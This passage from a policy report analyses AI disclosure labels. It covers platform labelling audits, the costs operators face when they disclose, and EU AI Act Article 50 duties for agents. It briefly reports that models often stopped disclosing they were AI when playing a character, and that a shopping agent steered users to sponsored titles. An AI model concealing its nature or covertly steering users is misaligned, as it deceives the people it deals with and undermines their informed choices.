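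The label's effect in week *t* is

*E*ₜ = *U*ₜ − *L*ₜ,

where *U* is average trust in the AI posts without labels and *L* is average trust in the same posts with labels. Suppose that *U* is 60 and *L* is 55 in the first week, and that they are 50 and 45 in the sixth. Trust in labelled posts has fallen by 10 points, but the effect of the label is still 5 points, so there is no label fatigue.

The comparison with unlabelled posts is essential because people's feelings about AI can change for reasons unrelated to labels. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long study of 1,996 people in which an AI that sought a relationship with them was more engaging and likable at first, but lost some of its appeal with repeated use. Without an unlabelled group, researchers could mistake such a decline for an effect of the label.

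To help separate habituation from loss of information, an experiment could vary the share of posts that are AI-made and labelled, say 10 percent for some people and 60 percent for others. If people who had seen the same number of labels responded less where labels were more common, loss of information would be the better explanation. People with fewer labels in their feeds would need more time to reach the same number.

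Such a study would need many participants, because it has to detect a change in an effect that is already small. With an 80 percent chance of success at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 31.4 (1 − *ρ*) / *δ*²,

where *δ* is the change in the label's effect, in standard deviations, and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's ratings in the two weeks compared. If the effect halves from 0.2 to 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.7, each group needs about 940 people. In the phone experiment, 32 of the 134 students who started dropped out within the first seven days. With similar losses, researchers would have to recruit about 1,240 people per group, or roughly 3,700 for the three groups, and about twice as many if they also varied the share of labelled posts.

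## How often labels appear, and why accounts avoid them

In an experiment, researchers decide which posts carry a label, but on a live platform a label appears only if the operator discloses the AI or the platform detects it. Many people who might respond to a label therefore never see one.

### Deepfakes on four platforms

At the end of August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used new accounts to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 20 keywords. Fifteen, such as "war", "trump" and "migrants", relate to systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These risks include threats to elections and public security. The other five keywords, such as "madewithai", concern AI. The searches returned 10,722 posts containing an image or a video.

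The share of these posts with an AI label ranged from 5 percent on X to 34 percent on Instagram. Nobody knew how many of the posts were AI-made, so these figures don't measure the share of AI-made posts that were labeled. To estimate that share, three of the researchers examined 500 posts by hand, 400 from the risk keywords and 100 from the AI keywords. Following European Commission guidelines from July 2026, they counted a post as a deepfake if it realistically showed something that exists or plausibly could, and would falsely appear authentic. They judged each post as a viewer with little digital experience might after watching it once.

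The paper found 43 deepfakes among the 400 risk posts, and 14 of the 43 (33 percent) had a label. Even if the 43 were a random sample of such deepfakes, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 47 percent. The paper's summary says platforms applied the labels, but the count seems to include labels that creators switched on themselves. X, for example, doesn't reveal who applied a label.

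The paper also reports a median of 160,000 views for the 59 deepfakes with available view counts. These apparently include labelled deepfakes and ones found through the AI keywords, so the median does not represent the audience for unlabelled deepfakes alone. The average was 8 million, so a few posts had very large audiences. The researchers also collected posts that the platforms were recommending, which are probably more popular than most.

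The researchers called a post AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts where they saw no clear signs carried an AI label. Nobody knows how often platforms label fakes that good. The sample also excluded text posts and posts with several images, and the researchers did not measure how many deepfakes the platforms had already removed. For AI agents, the biggest gap is that these rates describe posts and don't show what share of automated accounts carry an account label.

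A rate of 33 percent is above the 11 to 17 percent at which labels broke even in the earlier calculation from German data, but that calculation assumed that people see the labels. On Instagram, 40 percent of labels appeared only in the post's description, and on YouTube 18 percent did, so someone scrolling past would miss them.

### Uploads that platforms should recognise

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested automatic labelling. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image or video of a person walking down a street and got 17 files. They posted the files from an empty account without declaring them as AI-generated, then checked for labels 24 hours later.

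The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent:

| Platform | Uploads labelled | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| YouTube (video only) | 5 of 8 | 63% |

Two of the files, both from the tool Luma, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark. Without their seven uploads, the platforms labelled 34 of 52, or 65 percent. These files were the easy cases, since an operator who wants to hide can remove the marks before posting. The result shows how often platforms label files with intact marks, while the 33 percent describes posts that may no longer have them.

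The failures often involved other companies' tools. TikTok missed both OpenAI files, and X missed both files from CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company. Platforms also sometimes read a mark and use the data internally without showing it to users, Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Parsons helps run the main industry standard for signed records of origin.

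When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original marks had disappeared, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could read. Someone who saves a video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore remove these marks without meaning to. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file.

Platforms' labelling seems to be improving. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier test by Indicator in which Instagram labelled 14 percent of uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube about half. That test used fewer AI tools, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

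### Automated accounts on TikTok

The best evidence on accounts that post AI material in bulk comes from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) monitored 354 such accounts on TikTok from 13 August to 13 September 2025. They found them by creating a new TikTok account, watching AI videos to the end and skipping everything else, so that TikTok would show them more AI videos. Together, the monitored accounts had gained more than 4.5 billion views.

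The researchers call these accounts "agentic" because their operators use AI tools to produce posts with little human effort. They inferred this from content and posting patterns, but couldn't see what ran each account. Some may be AI agents in this report's sense, and others may be people who manually run an AI tool several times a day.

Their label counts add up to 25,150 posts:

| Disclosure | Posts | Share |
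|---|---|---|
| None | 13,934 | 55.4% |
| TikTok's label, applied by the creator | 7,630 | 30.3% |
| Mention of AI in the caption only | 2,946 | 11.7% |
| TikTok's label, applied by TikTok | 347 | 1.4% |
| None, and marked internally as not AI | 293 | 1.2% |

TikTok's 1.4 percent slightly understates its efforts, because it had less reason to label posts whose creators had already disclosed the AI. It labelled 2.4 percent of the 14,574 posts without a creator disclosure, which is still very low. The last row depends on how the researchers interpreted a hidden data field.

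The 354 accounts aren't a random sample of automated accounts. TikTok recommended more of whatever the researchers watched, and running their account from Italy brought in more Italian content. The study also can't show how often viewers noticed the labels.

Only 10 percent of creators labelled every post, 29.6 percent labelled none, and the other 60 percent labelled some. An operator trying to pass as human would be unlikely to label any posts, so much of the missing disclosure is probably carelessness. Of the creators who mentioned AI in captions, 85 percent put the mention near the start, where viewers could see it. A single account label covering every post would help careless operators but would not address those who never disclose.

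In November 2025, TikTok (2025) announced that it was testing invisible watermarks to support its labels, and it gave users a setting for seeing less AI material. It removed 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, according to Tubefilter (2026), though that category covers much more than AI accounts.

The clearest change is in who applies the labels. In 2025, TikTok had applied about 4 percent of the official labels on the monitored accounts' posts. In the 2026 audit, creators had applied 37 percent of the labels on TikTok, and the platform had applied most of them. The 2025 study followed selected accounts and the 2026 audit searched for keywords, so the size of the change is uncertain, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. No one appears to have repeated the 2025 count on automated accounts.

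### What honest disclosure costs

Accounts may omit labels deliberately as well as through carelessness, because disclosure can reduce engagement and trust. Several of the experiments described earlier found that labelled posts often get less engagement. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and consistently found that people have less trust in those who admit to using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Verdict reports that trust fell even when people disclosed modest uses such as proofreading.

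LeeYouk and Karahalios note that the penalty also appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The experiments suggest that people react mainly to the use of AI, so a legal duty to disclose would not spare honest operators the penalty, even though they would no longer be volunteering the information.

A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, examines why disclosure can lower trust. In written answers, participants raised doubts about whether using AI was a normal way to do the work, whether the person was committed to the work, and whether the result was authentic. In an experiment with hypothetical situations, disclosure lowered people's ratings on all three, which in turn lowered their trust.

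These findings fit influencers, businesses and professionals who use AI better than they fit accounts that an agent runs alone, because people don't expect commitment from an account such as a weather bot. But an operator whose AI persona poses as a real person relies on an appearance of authenticity that a label would call into question.

Some creators also worry that disclosing AI use will put people off. LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed a creator who made finance posts for an Instagram magazine and had not disclosed AI edits to the pictures, fearing that people would assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past. Another described the backlash against an artist who had used AI only to adjust an animation's colours. Two interviews are too few to establish how common such fears are. The evidence on whether labels reduce reach is mixed. Stanusch and colleagues found no relevant link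 between labels and views on TikTok, but operators chose which posts to label, so differences between the posts could have hidden a real drop in views caused by labels.

### The price of disclosure on Kickstarter

Wang and Liang found that AI projects on Kickstarter lost funding and backers after the platform's disclosure rule. At the rates they found, a project that would have raised $10,000 from 100 backers would instead raise roughly $6,020 from 76. The average pledge would fall from $100 to about $79, either because the remaining backers gave less or because the most generous ones left.

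If Wang and Liang's keyword search relied on what creators wrote, the projects it found from before the rule already mentioned AI, so the study doesn't quite compare disclosure with secrecy. Some of the measured loss may come from having to explain the AI in detail, and a project that had kept its use of AI secret could lose more or less than these figures suggest.

To find out why wording changed the losses, the researchers had a language model rewrite real Kickstarter disclosures, reversing one feature at a time, and asked participants how willing they would be to pledge. Disclosures that sounded authentic worked mostly by reducing suspicion of "AI washing" (deceptive claims about AI), while very enthusiastic ones increased it. A greater role for AI made the creator seem less competent.

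LeeYouk and Karahalios built a feed that lets creators explain more than a fixed tag does. Creators mark which parts of an image AI changed and explain why, and viewers can check a creator's past disclosures. In a trial with 15 creators and 15 viewers, creators found that the feed helped them explain their decisions precisely. Viewers used the records to judge trustworthiness, but liking a disclosure did not consistently make them trust what the image showed. A good record could benefit an operator who plans to keep an account for years.

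### When hiding pays

Not disclosing AI use is also risky. According to the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that trust falls further when someone else exposes the use of AI than when the user admits it. This agrees with the CDC experiment described earlier.

A simple model combines the two costs. Let *c* be what an operator loses by labelling an account, *e* what they lose if someone exposes it, and *q* the chance of exposure. Hiding pays if *qe* < *c*, or

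*q* < *c* / *e*.

Suppose a label would cost an AI influencer $1,500 a month in lost sponsorship, and being exposed would cost $5,000. Hiding pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 30 percent. If the platform adds a $2,500 penalty for each exposure, the threshold drops to 20 percent. A platform can therefore discourage hiding by improving detection, raising penalties, or making labels less costly.

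AI accounts can make a lot of money. The creator of Aitana López, an AI model with sponsored posts for major brands, reportedly earns up to $11,500 a month, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). But López is publicly known to be AI, so this doesn't show that hiding it would earn more.

Operators with disposable accounts lose almost nothing when they are exposed. Stanusch and colleagues found one account that disappeared and seemed to return under a new name, and another whose operator had two spare accounts. If an operator would lose less from exposure (*e*) than from labeling (*c*), hiding is the better choice even when exposure is certain. Penalties on single accounts will mostly influence operators who have an audience to lose.

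Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, argue that a mandatory disclosure policy can work if an organisation enforces it strictly, because the threat of exposure motivates people to comply. Without enforcement, the policy penalises the people who obey it.

### Instagram's rule for AI personas

Instagram has changed accounts' incentives both to use a label and to avoid one. In May 2026 it introduced an optional "AI creator" label for profiles. On 31 August it renamed the label "AI generated profile" and said it would limit the reach of profiles that feature an AI-generated person but don't carry the label (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles*). The company explained that people dislike finding out late that someone they follow isn't real. The old name was also ambiguous, since an "AI creator" could be a real person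 who makes things with AI.

Profiles that add the label keep their normal distribution, according to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*. Instagram notifies profiles it catches without the label and makes them ineligible for recommendation. TechSpot explains that people who don't follow these profiles will no longer see their posts recommended in Explore or Reels. This can also reduce the profiles' income, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. Even with normal distribution, the label can still put off viewers and sponsors.

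The rule covers less than its name suggests. People who use AI tools but appear as themselves don't need the label, and Bell (2026) notes in *Instagram Will Demote AI-Generated Influencers If They Don't Clearly Label Their Account* that Instagram isn't cracking down on other kinds of low-quality AI material. The rule depends on whether the person in the pictures is real, so a human who runs the profile of an AI-generated model by hand has to label it, while an agent that posts landscapes and answers comments apparently doesn't. Existing followers of a penalised profile may also keep seeing its posts without a label.

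### Automatic tags and human checks on X

X is the only one of the four audited platforms that doesn't explicitly require creators to label AI material, so it depends more on detection. At an industry event in New York in November 2026, its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed automatic tags that indicate whether and how a post used AI. According to Hutchinson, X hopes that creators who dispute a tag will supply information for training its detector. Because the tags apply to individual posts, an agent could have some posts tagged and others not, and people might assume a human wrote the untagged ones.

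Since October 2026, X has also required flagged accounts to pass a test that the user is a real person, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The test produces no label. It could catch unattended bots, but a person who runs an agent could presumably pass it and then let the agent go on posting.

Nobody appears to have published figures on compliance with either company's new measures. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected the posts for their audit just as Instagram announced its rule, so the audit can't show whether the rule worked. A useful test would be to list AI personas that had no label before 31 August and check them again some months later, counting separately those that added the label, lost reach, or disappeared. If the disappeared accounts weren't counted separately, those that closed and reopened under another name would look like successes.

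### People wrongly tagged as AI

More automatic labelling also means more false labels on human work. Their frequency depends on how common AI posts are as well as on the detector. If a share *p* of posts are AI-made, and the detector tags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of human posts, then the share of tags that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)*f* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Suppose a detector catches 60 percent of AI posts and wrongly tags 1 percent of human ones. If 10 percent of posts are AI-made, 13 percent of its tags are wrong. If only 2 percent are AI-made, 45 percent are wrong. The same detector could therefore be tolerable in a feed full of AI videos but unacceptable in a community of photographers, where few posts are AI-made.

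A low error rate can still affect most people who post a lot. If 1 percent of posts get a false tag and the errors are independent, someone who posts 200 times a year has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one. The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector that mistakes one of a person's polished photographs for AI is likely to mistake the next. Fewer people would then get false tags, but some would get them repeatedly.

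The experiments with health posts and group bargaining put AI labels on human work and human players, so they show how others treat people who are wrongly tagged. A false label seems to carry much the same penalty as a true one, since readers usually can't tell the difference. No one has measured how much income or reach wrongly tagged creators lose on real platforms.

Instagram could stop recommending a real person's account if it mistakes them for an AI. They would be notified through Account Status, a page where users check for restrictions. In a study publicised by the London School of Economics, pole dancing creators criticised this tool as opaque and ineffective. Those creators were dealing with hidden restrictions on their posts, so their experience may not carry over to AI labels, but it gives reason to doubt that a wrongly flagged person could easily get the decision reversed. Under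 the published terms, they could also avoid the penalty by adding the label, but that would mean falsely declaring themselves to be AI.

YouTube lets creators remove a label that its internal detection system applied, but not one based on more reliable signals. This protects creators from the detector's mistakes, but it also lets a dishonest operator remove a correct label whenever the file lacks those signals.

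## What the EU AI Act requires of AI agents, and how the evidence bears on each duty

Instagram and X can change their labelling rules at any time. Operators whose agents reach people in the European Union may also have a legal duty to disclose under Article 50 of the AI Act. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026.

The EU AI Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses the system in a professional capacity. A company that builds an agent for its own business is both.

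| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI | Provider | The fact is obvious |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI-made images, audio, video and text | Provider | The AI only does standard editing |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Art, satire and fiction need only a lighter disclosure |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed the text, and someone takes editorial responsibility |

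Each duty also has an exception for legally authorised crime-fighting. The information must be clear and reach people by their first interaction or exposure, according to the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 50*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

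### Which agents must disclose that they are AI

The duty to inform people about an interaction depends on four conditions:

- The product is an AI system, which rules out simple scripts such as out-of-office replies.
- Its purpose includes interaction, so people can send it something and it can respond.
- The interaction is direct, with no human passing on the AI's output.
- The other party is a human being.

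The European Commission's examples of AI systems that interact directly with people include AI bots on social networks, coding agents and companion chatbots. A single exchange counts as interaction, even if the AI starts it.

This duty probably wouldn't cover many of the bots that carried Twitter's "Automated" label, because a program that, for example, posts paintings from a fixed list isn't an AI system. It also doesn't seem to cover an AI account that publishes pictures but can't respond to anyone, though the pictures may need labels.

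A human's ability to step in doesn't remove the duty to disclose. The Weibo influencers' agents posted replies without approval, so in the EU their provider would have to make them disclose that they are AI. An influencer who properly reviewed each AI draft and sent it personally would not need a notice.

### Naming the person behind the agent

An agent that books a table or negotiates a price deals with people who never chose to use it. The European Commission therefore expects agents to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for (in legal terms, their principal).

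Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet. In that case, the Commission wants them to design it to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when asking for authorisation. The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity with electronic credentials like those in the EU's digital identity wallets.

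The duty to name the principal, the person or organization an agent acts for, has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI. Article 50 requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission reads it as also requiring the principal's name, because it holds that whoever the software acts for should be accountable. A provider could challenge this reading in court.

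The duty is also in tension with the Commission's advice that machine-readable marks should not involve processing information about a work's creator. An agent would have to name its owner to anyone who replied to a picture it posted, even though the mark in the picture would not identify the owner.

### What counts as informing someone

Providers can choose the form of the notice. The European Commission suggests a banner near the text box, a greeting that mentions AI, or a spoken statement at the start of a call. It considers some methods insufficient on their own, including a clause in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can read, and a vague word like "assistant". A notice also fails if people can easily miss it.

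That could be a problem for account labels. Reddit now shows its "App" tag on profiles, so someone who answers a tagged account's comment may never see the tag. A provider who relied on the tag alone would probably not meet the requirement, and would be safer if the agent also identified itself as AI in its replies.

The Commission also expects agents to disclose what they are whenever someone asks, or when a person seems confused about it.

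A provider can omit the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, a test taken from consumer law, that they are dealing with an AI. The provider first works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target audience, and then judges whether an average member of that group would have almost no doubt that it is an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot open to the general public doesn't if its users include children or others who may not recognise it as AI. Agents on ordinary social networks will therefore almost never qualify.

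One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission says periodic reminders are likely to be needed in riskier settings, such as AI companions, health and financial advice, and conversations with children. It also asks providers to keep notices proportionate, to avoid "banner blindness".

### Labels on what an agent publishes

An agent's posts can need labels even if it never talks to anyone. The European Commission's definition of a deepfake, which Rijsbosch and colleagues used in their audit, covers realistic photographs of an AI influencer even though the person shown doesn't exist. The lighter rule for creative works doesn't cover a realistic synthetic influencer that only demonstrates a sponsored product.

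Deployers must label AI text that they publish to inform the public about matters such as politics, health or consumer safety. The exception for human review requires at least a fact-check by someone with relevant knowledge. A spelling check doesn't count, and the exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the review. An agent that posts about politics without human review can't qualify for the exception.

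A voluntary Code of Practice, published in June 2026, gives providers and deployers a recognised way to show compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, an EU advisory body of member states, judged it adequate, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The Code covers machine-readable marks and content labels, but not the notice that someone is dealing with an AI. A provider can therefore use it for an agent's pictures, but has to work out without it how the agent should tell people that it is an AI.

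### Enforcers and fines

Each member state appoints national market surveillance authorities, which do most of the enforcing. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority.

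The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, and a small firm with a turnover of €4 million could face up to €120,000.

Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but the duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI system had no grace period.

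### A hobbyist's agent on a social network

Suppose Ana, who lives in Portugal, downloads a free open-source agent and connects it to a commercial language model. She gives it an account under an invented human name. The agent posts about her town's housing policy and argues with anyone who replies. Ana earns nothing from it and doesn't check its posts.

The people who argue with the agent are interacting directly with an AI and have no obvious way to know it. Someone should have made the agent disclose that it is an AI, but it is hard to say who.

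The agent's developers are the first candidates for the role of provider. Releasing the agent as open source doesn't exempt them, because the Act's open-source exclusion doesn't extend to Article 50. But under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, developers are providers only if they place a system on the market or put it into service. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A company that gives away an agent to attract customers probably does this, but volunteers who share code in their spare time may not.

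Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use to a deployer, or for one's own use. Ana isn't a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. So volunteers who supplied a system only to people like her might not be providers on this ground either. If they published only components that Ana assembled into an agent, the European Commission exempts them.

A company that sells only access to its language model isn't responsible under Article 50, because the article applies to AI systems and doesn't explicitly cover models. The Commission only encourages such companies to build in ways of identifying AI.

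Ana could be the provider, since a private individual can be one and building a system for one's own use can count as putting it into service. If she assembled or substantially modified the agent, a literal reading of the Act might make her responsible for its disclosure. But a provider acts under its own name or trademark, and Ana's agent uses an invented name. The Commission's example of a provider that builds a system for its own use is also a company or other organisation, so it isn't clear that an authority would pursue a hobbyist.

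The exclusion for personal use frees Ana from a deployer's duties. She doesn't have to label the agent's posts as AI-written, although they concern public policy and nobody has reviewed them. She also wouldn't have to label a deepfake of the mayor, though other laws, such as those on personal data, would still apply. If the account began to earn her money regularly, she would become a deployer and would have to label new posts of the same kind.

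The exclusion doesn't remove a provider's duties, so whoever provides the agent must still make it disclose that it is AI. But if volunteers wrote the agent and Ana runs it unchanged, perhaps nobody is legally required to notify the people in these arguments. A court might interpret "provider" more broadly to avoid that result.

The platform isn't a deployer either. The Commission ties that role to responsibility for deciding whether and how to use an AI system. Ana made those decisions, and the network only hosts the posts. The Commission "strongly encourages" platforms to preserve marks and labels but doesn't require them to. A platform that ran its own AI commenter, as Weibo does, would normally be both provider and deployer.

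### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act regulates platforms directly, requiring those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. It lists prominent markings on realistic fakes as one way to reduce those risks.

Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this isn't a direct obligation to label. But in its guidance on elections, the Commission recommends labels and asks platforms to keep them when users reshare a post. The provision also covers fakes made without AI and applies no matter who posted them. A very large platform could therefore be expected to label Ana's deepfake of the mayor even though Ana doesn't have to.

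The provision covers images, audio and video, but not text or accounts, so it doesn't apply to the agent's written arguments. The platform's own rules matter more for those, because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their terms of service. If a network's terms require labels on automated accounts, it has to enforce that rule for Ana's agent. Otherwise, it has no comparable duty to label the account.

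Rijsbosch and colleagues cite legal scholars who doubt that a platform would have to remove a post that breaches the AI Act's disclosure rules. Smaller networks don't have the systemic-risk duties.

### Disclosure at first contact

The European Commission wants the notice at first contact to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI, and adjust their trust to the situation. The evidence differs from one benefit to another.

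The evidence is strongest that disclosure helps people make informed decisions. Customers bought far less from a sales chatbot that disclosed it was a machine, and fewer truck drivers responded to an automated call that did the same. These results are bad for the caller, but they show that people use the information to decide whether to continue. Some may also use it to choose the AI, as most job applicants did when they could pick between a human and an AI interviewer.

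There is much less evidence that the notice reduces overreliance. A plain AI notice did not detectably weaken the influence of the flattering chatbot or the persuasive one, but disclosing the persuasive chatbot's purpose and instructions did weaken its influence. Article 50 requires only the plain notice. Providers can disclose the purpose voluntarily, but those that profit from persuasion have little reason to.

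Whether a notice makes people's trust more accurate seems to depend on their experience with the agent. Players in the investment game learned to prefer the generous bots once labels identified them, but someone who meets an agent once can only judge it by their opinion of AI in general.

The duty to answer truthfully when people ask whether they are talking to an AI could also protect them later in a conversation, when they have forgotten the opening notice. It is harder to meet than a duty to show a fixed banner, because models often stopped disclosing that they were AI when instructed to play a detailed character. Providers would need to test an agent in the roles its users are likely to give it.

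### Labels on public-interest text and deepfakes

AI labels on policy messages did not make them detectably less persuasive, and labels on headlines reduced belief in true and false ones alike. The duty to label public-interest text therefore does little to correct people's trust, and it could do harm where the text is accurate. In the experiment with real health posts, an AI notice slightly lowered the credibility of sound advice. The duty also covers an AI-written storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile, an example from the European Commission, unless a person has reviewed it.

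The exception for human review could make this label more useful. If publishers labeled only unreviewed text, readers could infer from the label that no responsible person had checked the facts, which is a better reason for caution than the use of AI. But readers can't learn about the exception from the words "AI-generated", and publishers may label reviewed text too. The label "AI-generated, not reviewed by a person" would make the lack of review clear, though none of the experiments described earlier tested that wording.

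Labels on deepfakes have a larger effect. Warning viewers that a confession was a deepfake removed most of the confession's effect on them. But the law requires only a disclosure that AI generated or manipulated the content. In American experiments, labels of that kind lowered belief less than labels that also warned that the content might mislead.

The exclusion for personal use also limits how many deepfakes carry a label. Let *x* be the share of deepfakes that private individuals post for non-professional reasons, and *c* the share of the others that their deployers label. If individuals label none of theirs, coverage is

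(1 − *x*)*c*.

If private individuals post half of all deepfakes and professionals label 80 percent of the rest, 40 percent of deepfakes will carry a label. That would still be above the break-even point estimated from the German data. Even if professionals labelled all of theirs, half of all deepfakes would have no label. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that platforms' own labelling is likely to remain essential, since the exclusion could apply to a large share of users.

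### Naming the principal and repeating the notice

No experiment described earlier isolates the effect of naming the person behind an AI agent. In the bargaining game, telling players that the AI represented a human barely changed how they treated it, but the instructions didn't name that human. If the effect depends on the reputation of whoever is named, as it did with Facebook's state-media labels, naming them would serve the European Commission's aim of well-judged trust only where that reputation is deserved.

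Naming an agent's principal may not reveal a conflict of interest. A shopper might reasonably assume that a shopping agent acts for them, even if it steers them to sponsored titles, as the e-book agent did. To protect the shopper, the agent would have to disclose that someone else pays for its recommendations, which the Commission's advice on agents doesn't clearly include. EU consumer law might require this disclosure, because it prohibits some misleading omissions.

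The evidence supports the Commission's caution about repeating notices. People's attention to security warnings faded with repetition but partly recovered overnight. This suggests that a notice at the start of each day's conversation could work better than frequent notices within a conversation. Researchers haven't yet tested this with AI notices. The Commission thinks lonely users of AI companions are among those most likely to need reminders, but some researchers fear that reminders could distress them.

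### Disclosure as a right

Article 50 can also be defended without claiming that notices change behaviour. The European Commission refers to a "right to be informed" when it explains why it reads the "obvious" exception narrowly, and it also connects transparency with personal autonomy and human dignity.

The argument begins with people's interest in deciding whom they confide in, argue with and spend time on. An operator who hides that an account is software makes part of that decision for them, even if they would have chosen the same. Suppose a widower chats every evening with a software-run account that he believes belongs to another widower. He enjoys it and loses no money. If he learned the truth, he would have a legitimate complaint about those evenings, whether or not he kept chatting.

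On this view, an average effect close to zero doesn't show that a notice has failed. A label stating that sweets contain gelatine matters to a vegetarian even if total sales stay the same. An AI notice can likewise determine what a few people choose while hardly altering the average.

The right also explains why the Commission would want a notice even on a chatbot that nearly everyone recognises as one. The notice has little effect overall, but it is easy to provide and protects the few people who don't realise they are talking to a machine.

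Even if disclosure is a right, evidence matters because a notice can't inform people who don't see it. The main test is then whether people notice and understand the label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's prominent chatbot label passes this test, but Twitter's state-media tags do not. A label also fails if readers take it as proof that a post is false.

One objection to mandatory disclosure is that people might accept undisclosed bots if these produced better results, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggested. A right to disclosure that people could waive in advance would allow for this, but Article 50 has no general provision for waiving it by consent.

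Another objection is that disclosure can harm third parties. Human creators' work can be wrongly labelled as AI-generated, and unlabelled fakes can seem more authentic. These harms come mainly from labels on content, and an agent that tells a user it is an AI does little harm to anyone else.

The argument from rights is also weaker for content. Someone reading a storm warning isn't confiding in its author and mainly needs to know whether the storm is coming. The case for telling people they are talking to software is therefore stronger than the case for telling them software wrote a paragraph.

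If the right belongs to the person in the conversation, it shouldn't matter whether a company or a hobbyist runs the agent, and the possible gap in Ana's case is a defect in the law. Someone who sees Article 50 mainly as a defence against large-scale manipulation could accept the gap, because one hobbyist usually reaches few people. This reason is weaker when one hobbyist can run hundreds of agents.

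### China, California and New York

China gives platforms more responsibility. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and marks in a file's data, and users must declare AI-made material when they post it. Platforms check uploads and tell viewers whether the material is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. In the simulated Chinese video feeds, a "suspected" label with a request to verify increased avoidance the most, so the vaguest category may have the largest side effects.

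Since 2019, California has prohibited anyone from using a bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under this law. The law could apply to a hobbyist like Ana, but only if she intended to mislead people for one of those purposes, whereas the EU's duty doesn't depend on intent.

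California and New York also regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the three-hour reminder only for users the operator knows to be minors, and requires a notice to adults if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

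The EU sets no interval for reminders and leaves providers to judge when they are needed. A fixed interval like New York's three hours is easier to enforce, but it is long enough to miss many heavy users. Someone who talked to an AI companion for two hours every evening would see the opening notice each time but never the reminder.

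## Platforms where most accounts are agents

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that humans outnumber agents. The result is very different when most accounts are agents. Suppose that 90 of a platform's 100 accounts are agents and that 45 of them carry a label. The 55 unlabelled accounts are 45 agents and 10 humans, so an unlabelled account has an 82 percent chance of being an agent. On a platform where only 20 of 100 accounts are agents, the same coverage lowered that chance to 11 percent.

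An unlabelled account is as likely to be human as not when there are as many unlabelled agents as humans. If agents make up a share *p* of accounts, this takes a coverage of

*s* = (2*p* − 1) / *p*.

| Agents per 100 accounts | Agents that need a label | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 33% |
| 75 | 50 | 67% |
| 90 | 80 | 89% |
| 99 | 98 | 99% |

The audit of four large platforms found labels on about a third of deepfakes, so labelling 89 percent of agents would be far better than current practice. Even then, an unlabelled account would be about as likely to be an agent as a human.

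### Marking the humans

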